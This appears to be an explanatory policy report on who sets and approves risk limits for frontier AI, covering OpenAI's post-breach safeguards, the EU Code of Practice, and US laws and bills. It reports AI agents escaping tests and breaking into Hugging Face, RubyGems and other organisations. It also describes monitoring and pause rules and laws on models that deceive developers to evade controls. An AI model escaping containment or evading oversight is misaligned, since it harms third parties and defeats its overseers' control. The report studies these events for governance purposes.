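Supporters of the release could answer that delay also leaves people exposed. Defenders can use Astra to find weaknesses before criminals do, and if a less careful developer was about to release a similar model, hospitals and businesses would benefit from a head start. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for releasing the model to everybody at once, since the defenders' advantage comes from having it first.

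The use of the model also changed quickly. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the system card about Dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to reassess a model when a significant change in how people use it makes the old assessment out of date, and the new section suggests that OpenAI did so. But an agent that runs all day and acts through its user's accounts poses different risks to outsiders than a chatbot does, and OpenAI itself decided whether to accept them.

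### What OpenAI changed

After the breaches, OpenAI rebuilt the environments where it trains and tests models. Code written by a model now has to run in stronger isolation, and two separate layers of controls restrict what high-risk work can reach. OpenAI designed them so that one broken safeguard shouldn't let an agent onto the internet.

OpenAI also began monitoring all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

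This rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June. Staff then seem to have needed a reason to stop the test, whereas under the new rule they need proof that it is safe to continue. The FAA also puts the burden of proof on rocket companies, but its staff don't work for those companies. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, could face pressure to call an alarm false if a pause would delay an important model.

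OpenAI was also building a tool to shut down all tests of a particular kind across the company, and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert. It promised to settle who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and allow work to resume. The need to clarify this after the breach suggests that the earlier rules were much clearer about who could approve a release than about who could stop a test.

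These measures reduced the danger, and the monitoring may have contributed to later pauses in training. Parekh reported that by late September OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. But the measures did not give Hugging Face or an Australian patient any part in deciding what risk was acceptable.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had reached agreements with four outside organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each examines an agreed part of OpenAI's work and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

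| Change | What it does about the danger | What it gives outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | Makes it harder for agents to reach other organisations | Nothing directly |
| Monitoring and the 30-minute rule | Makes staff pause suspicious work unless they can clear it | Nothing directly |
| Company-wide shutdown tool | Should let staff stop a test faster | Nothing directly |
| Clearer responsibility for telling victims | May give victims time to protect themselves | Earlier information |
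| Embedded assessors | May find problems that staff missed | Independent information, within limits OpenAI has agreed |

The assessors could make a real difference, because an organisation already inside the company might notice a warning like the one on 27 June as it happened. METR and Redwood had to work within a single week in July. But the assessors don't represent the people at risk, and OpenAI agreed to their scope. A critical report would give a legislator or a journalist something to act on, but the chief executive would still decide whether to release the model.

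Australians got more of a hearing from their own parliament. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that an inquiry in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, on 6 October. Altman, who has the final say on residual risk under OpenAI's rules, didn't attend. At a senator's request, the government later released the emails showing how long OpenAI had waited. The inquiry couldn't undo the breach or veto the next test, but its questioners were accountable to Australian voters, and the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

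## The EU Code of Practice: firms set the criterion and regulators review it

Australia's inquiry could question OpenAI about its tests but couldn't stop it from running another. The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, its officials have been able to inspect frontier models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. But EU law sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose. Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company writes its own risk acceptance criterion, applies it to its own models and sends regulators its reasons.

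### From a legal duty to a company's own limit

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk from the most powerful models that has a significant impact on the EU market, for example by damaging public health, security or fundamental rights, and that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Article 55 requires the model's provider, usually its developer, to test it and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

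Article 55 doesn't say how much risk may remain after mitigation. It also concerns risks to the EU, so it doesn't clearly protect Australians if an AI agent breaks into their government's website.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code in July 2025 to show providers how to comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires a provider that doesn't sign to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

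Commitment 4, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, covers risk acceptance. A provider first divides each risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, though they may also include estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, so the provider always defines the next tier in advance.

Providers must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For any other risk, they may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit it.

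Suppose a provider writes these tiers for cyberattacks.

| Tier | What the model can do in tests | Safeguards the provider requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known weaknesses to a beginner | Training to refuse harmful requests |
| 2 | Break into a small company's network in at least 20% of attempts | Monitoring, and identity checks for some users |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended power company | Access only for approved defenders |

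Its new model breaks into the small company's network in 16% of attempts, which is below the second tier. But the Code requires a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and attackers can bypass safeguards. If the provider thinks its tests may have understated the success rate by five percentage points, it should treat the score as 21%. The model then needs the safeguards for the second tier.

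The provider must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. If each of the four dangers had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 250, which a company might reject even though it accepted each danger separately. But the Code lets providers describe a risk in words such as "moderate", and four ratings of "moderate" can't be added up to give the overall risk.

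A provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The provider chose the 20% in this example. A competitor could set its second tier at 50% and release an equally capable model with only the basic safeguards. Both companies must justify their tiers, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could challenge either company's choice. But the Code doesn't define "acceptable", so the AI Office has no official figure to compare with the looser limit.

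The Code also lets the company choose who signs. It recommends that a board committee oversee systemic risk and that the executives who run research or products be responsible for managing it. A separate executive, who runs neither, should monitor how they do so. This division of work is sensible, but all of these people can come from within the company.

### What regulators learn, and when

In return for this freedom, the provider must write a Model Report for the AI Office before releasing a model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. OpenAI's governance framework repeats this last requirement almost word for word.

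The AI Office can check these conditions later. A provider might write that its cyber risk is acceptable as long as outside testers can't reliably get round the model's refusals. If a tester then publishes a reliable method, the provider has to update the report. A serious incident or near miss can also require an update, and providers of the most capable models must normally send a new version every six months. This is stricter than the yearly expiry date on many companies' risk acceptance forms.

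The report must also describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside it influenced the decision. In its safety framework, the company must explain whether input from "external actors, including governments" affects such decisions and, if so, by what process. These rules only require disclosure, so a company that truthfully reports no government influence still complies.

| What the provider sends | Deadline |
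|---|---|
| Safety framework | Five business days after the company approves it, which must be at least two weeks before release |
| Model Report | By the time of release |
| Full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts that the provider is acting in good faith | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime |
| Updated Model Report | Five business days after the company approves it |
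| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the provider learns that its model was involved |

The AI Office may receive the Model Report on the day the model is released to the public, and in some cases the full version arrives three weeks later. The provider doesn't have to wait for a response before release, whereas a rocket company needs a licence from the FAA before it launches. The AI Office therefore reviews a decision the provider has already made, and its silence doesn't count as approval.

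A late review can still limit the harm if the model runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can withdraw it. It is much less useful once people have downloaded the model. The AI Office does at least receive a Model Report that providers can't redact unless national security law requires it, whereas Anthropic could remove commercially sensitive evidence from METR's published assessment.

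The public sees less than regulators do, because a provider publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code lists surveys and community consultations as one of eight suggested ways to gather background information on a risk. The manager of a hospital that an attacker might target could take part in one, but the provider doesn't have to hold it, and she would have no say over the risk tiers.

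### How companies have used their freedom

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they quoted the relevant text and suggested an improvement.

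Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each point.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
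| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it would accept. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it will accept. But outsiders can't easily tell what that level is or notice when the company raises it.

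Most of the companies also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which could lower standards across the whole industry. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

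These results describe companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos also worked on this study, so a company that rejects their approach would lose marks for that. This matters less for the finding on risk tolerance, because the researchers objected to the lack of any measurable condition, numerical or not, and the Code also requires measurable tiers.

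Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026, now makes risk acceptance a separate step. The company identifies a risk, assesses it, adds safeguards, assesses the residual risk and then decides whether to accept it. It judges risks mainly against its Critical Capability Levels, which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards.

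A separate step makes it harder for a company to accept a risk without noticing, as OpenAI's on-call staff may have done when they let the hacking test continue. It also focuses attention on the danger outsiders would face once the safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind (2025) had already promised "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in the previous version.

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but describes its new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page says the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", so unless a law requires an outsider's involvement, the company decides whether anyone else takes part.

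### Who sets the limit for aircraft

Aircraft makers also know more about their designs than any official does, but the FAA sets their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would have such a failure about once a century.

Aviation regulators worked this figure out from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them:

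1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 was openly arbitrary, so even aviation's famous number is partly a guess. A manufacturer still can't replace it with a looser one.

A public limit on risk is much less useful if the company controls the estimate of that risk. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing had rated a malfunction of that software as less than catastrophic, so the software didn't have to meet the strictest limit. An AI regulator would need to check a developer's measurements as well as set the criterion.

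### Should companies write the criterion?

Developers have a good claim to do some of this work. The people who trained a model know best where it might be dangerous and which tests it could pass by accident. They can also react faster than a legislature. The experts who led the Code's drafting suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. By contrast, OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about its hacking abilities.

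The science is also unsettled, and if the Commission had fixed a test score in 2025, companies might soon have learned to pass it without making their models safer. Under the Code, a provider's framework must be "state-of-the-art", so if one company finds a better way to measure a danger, regulators can ask why the others haven't adopted it. The SaferAI study gives this argument some support, since companies could triple the median score just by copying one another.

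But these are mostly reasons to let companies measure the risk. A developer's engineers have no special knowledge of how much danger a hospital's patients should bear for a better chatbot, because that is a question about values. Speed isn't a strong reason to let companies set the limit either, since models and tests change every few months but the number of deaths a society will tolerate doesn't have to change with them. A public authority could set that number and let companies update their tests as often as they liked.

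Uncertainty is a better argument against a public limit on deaths, because such a limit is hard to enforce when experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands. But the AI Office could still compare a provider's estimate with the limit, and the provider would have to defend that estimate. The Code could include a public limit without much rewriting, since its tiers may already contain estimates of risk.

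Letting each company set its own limit also means the least cautious one can determine how much danger outsiders face. If four providers require strong safeguards at 20% and a fifth waits until 50%, criminals will use the fifth provider's model, which gives the other four a reason to loosen their own tiers. The Code makes such loosening easier to spot by requiring a provider to record how and why it changed its framework, but doesn't forbid it.

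The AI Act, the law behind this system, has democratic backing because the elected European Parliament and the governments of the member states both approved it. But they authorised only a procedure, and nobody answerable to European voters has decided how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to keep its model off the market.

### Enforcement begins

The AI Office could do little to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models even before release, restrict market access, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

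A fine can work where the prospect of paying damages fails. In the earlier example, a company worth $100 billion had no financial reason to buy a $1 billion safeguard against a $5 trillion disaster. But the AI Office can fine a company for managing a risk badly even if no disaster has happened. If the company had annual sales of $40 billion, the fine could reach $1.2 billion. The safeguard would then be worth buying if the company thought its chance of being caught and fined the maximum was more than five in six.

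That would take a capable regulator. The experts who led the drafting had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to enforce the whole Act. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July that the unit using the new powers had 36 people.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A hospital could now complain to a public body, but the complaint wouldn't give it a veto.

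The summer's breaches soon became the main test of the new powers. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during a test. Both companies volunteered documents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more. Soares adds that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI also hadn't filed a report the AI Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

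On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

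### The research exemption

The investigations may depend on whether the AI Act applied to the tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* quotes the exemption, which covers models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

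Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly covers testing. The Act regulates products, and he called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. His comments first appeared in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the EU wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

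Article 55 gives the Commission some support. It requires providers to deal with risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the Commission told Soares that these duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Duties with that scope are hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything a developer does before a sale.

Internal use may also bring a model under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for some purely internal uses doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. It is much less clear whether a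 hacking test counts as putting a system into service.

The Commission's comparison with a virus makes sense as policy. Lawmakers can reasonably leave research alone while its dangers stay inside the laboratory, but that reason no longer applies once an agent runs programs on another company's servers. But courts may hold the Commission to the exemption's wording, and Scannell may be right that its drafters never imagined this situation.

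A narrow ruling would leave a large gap, because developers often test their most dangerous models with some safeguards switched off. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also respond to an order against one model by shutting it down and using another. He thinks regulators should specify what they can require to prevent another incident, which might include cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

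Even if the Commission wins the argument, on its official's reading it could enforce the Act only after a model had escaped. The agents hadn't yet reached Hugging Face when OpenAI's staff allowed the hacking test to continue on 27 June, so on that reading the decision was still OpenAI's to make.

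## US laws and bills on who may approve a frontier model

No US law requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. California's law, the most important in force, makes developers publish safety rules and follow them. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, the White House and developers proposed competing plans for a national system, some of which would let a public official refuse a release.

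### California lets developers set the level

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

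These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human involvement, or evade human control.

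The harm must also come from a single incident. Suppose criminals use a model to rob 50,000 small businesses of $40,000 each, in separate attacks. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold, so the law probably wouldn't treat the danger as catastrophic.

SB 53 doesn't set a probability of catastrophe above which a company must hold back a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government the means to check their claims.

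An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for a committee of the state assembly. The bill would have let a court or a state agency judge whether a developer had accepted too much risk, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

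Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a public safety agency within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report a similar break-in. Developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*.

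Only the state's attorney general can sue for a violation of SB 53, so a hospital harmed because a developer ignored its own framework couldn't sue under the law. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have these duties.

### The complaint about Astra

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would place each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't published tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or Astra.

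OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular laws. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger shown most clearly by the agents that escaped that summer.

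OpenAI may have rated the models privately, and only a court could settle whether it broke the law. Even if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could probably have complied by publishing four ratings and releasing Astra as it did. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said of the developers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's law, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws in California and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the three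 laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

### A voluntary accord at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

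Each company that signed the accord promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The promises are voluntary, but the accord left open the possibility of turning them into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the promises "morally binding" and planned to appoint someone to oversee them.

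The administration has since put some pressure on the companies. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported the creation of a White House Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December, the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

An auditor can check whether a company's filters block the requests they should block, but that doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the people exposed to it. The accord leaves that decision to the company. Trump's signature gives the arrangement some public backing because he was elected, but he used his authority to leave the developers in charge, telling reporters that "they have to self-police".

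### Who could refuse under the federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original version in July, with sponsors from both parties. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* (Foundation for American Innovation) explains that this version let a cabinet secretary suspend a model's development or release, but also gave federal rules precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Lori Trahan, a Democrat,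 has since dropped the override of state laws. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, hasn't formally joined the revised bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) excluded risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from one of its main definitions. The government would therefore have had a say over companies' risks without having to count some of its own.

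Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a licence from a regulator before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If developers already clear their models with officials informally, the public would at least know under a statute who decides and on what grounds.

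The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, gives government the largest role. Officials would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A public body would then set the risk acceptance criterion and make the final decision.

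The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a specified amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Anthropic had circulated a draft law of its own in October. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, submit them to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Under the leaked text, it would be hard for the government to stop such a model.

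According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), evaluators paid by the developer would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The department would have to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. No other federal agency could suspend a model under the framework.

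A judge would protect companies from an administration that used safety as an excuse to punish a firm it disliked. But the word "imminent" could exclude a serious danger that developed slowly. If a model gave terrorists the knowledge to build a weapon over two years, the department might struggle to show that the attack was imminent when the model was released, and it couldn't recall the knowledge afterwards. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

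Amodei went further in his November essay, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The government would decide earlier under his plan than under his company's draft, because it could refuse a training run before there was a finished model to release.

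| Law or proposal | Who could refuse | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only the developer | In force |
| White House accord | Only the developer | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, whose approval is needed before release | Announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary, after government testing | Discussion draft |
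| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Circulated to legislators |
| Amodei's plan | Government, including over training | Published essay |

Other proposals are narrower or more drastic. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, July 2026). A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to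 deploy advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control.

### The difference between blocking and approving

Officials who can only block a model have to act before it is released, whereas a licensing law bars release until they approve it. Suppose a regulator receives ten models in a year but has the staff to examine only six properly. The other four would be released unexamined if the regulator could only block models, but would be held back if the law required approval.

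American drug law shows how much approval rules can matter. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept restarting the 60-day period by asking for more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

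The outcome depended on one stubborn official. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a drug needed the FDA's explicit approval. The FRONTIER Act's power to block is closer to the old drug law, and the MONITOR Act is closer to the new one.

Kelsey had no share in the profits from thalidomide, which is the strongest practical argument for a public decision. The company's staff may have been just as competent, but they had reasons to interpret weak evidence favourably. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs makes the same argument about AI in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception".

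A public authority can also address risks that no single developer can. In the earlier example of five equally capable models, no developer could reduce the risk of a terrorist attack by withdrawing only its own model, but a regulator with power over all five could remove the risk. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, likewise argues that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company.

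### Objections to a public approver

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large AI company might welcome an expensive approval process because smaller rivals couldn't afford it. OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models when governments first considered regulating them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

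A regulator can also become too lenient with the companies it knows best. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one US agency both regulated offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it. An inspector general found that staff at one of its offices had accepted sports tickets and other gifts from oil companies.

The two kinds of capture need different remedies. Exempting small companies, as California does for most of SB 53's duties, addresses Sacks's concern about rivals. Using government testers whom the developers don't pay, as in the SAFE AI Act, would help prevent leniency. Neither remedy is complete, but capture is a weak argument for self-regulation, because a company that regulates itself doesn't have to persuade a regulator at all.

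Lack of expertise is a more immediate problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, would have to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. An overworked examiner might approve whatever the company submitted, which could be worse than having no examiner if the public took the approval seriously.

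But there are only about five frontier laboratories, and the Institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry to do it. If each laboratory submitted four models a year, and each model took ten people two months to test, the work would need about 33 full-time testers. A national government could afford that, although monitoring how the companies use their models internally would take more.

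Hiring these people without creating conflicts of interest would be harder. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how few specialists there are and how easily they move between companies and the bodies that oversee them.

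The best evidence on delay also comes from drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Other causes may explain part of the fall, but patients almost certainly waited longer for some useful treatments. In 1992, Congress began charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the next decade. The fees also made the FDA partly dependent on the industry, which increased the risk of capture.

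AI models change faster than drugs, and a year-long review could keep a useful model off the market until it was obsolete. Legislation would also take time, because most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would go on approving most of their own releases until the middle of 2028, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

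The last objection is about lost benefits. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) warned that SB 1047 would seriously hinder the development of advanced AI in California. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could test this prediction. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. Everyone will know which official approved a model that helps kill 50 people, but people who die because she delayed a model that would have helped find a cure will probably never know that the delay was responsible.

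But people harmed by delay can organise. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters, demanding faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later made it easier for seriously ill patients to get them. A public regulator could hear from both the activists and people worried about side effects, while a company has a stronger reason to listen to its customers than to outsiders.

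The comparison with medicine also favours having a public body approve AI. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug even though patients choose whether to take it and hope to benefit, whereas a frontier model can harm people who never chose to use it.

### What polls show

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, based on a survey of 3,128 American adults. Given a choice, about 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. The question is useful because it made people weigh safety rules against speed.

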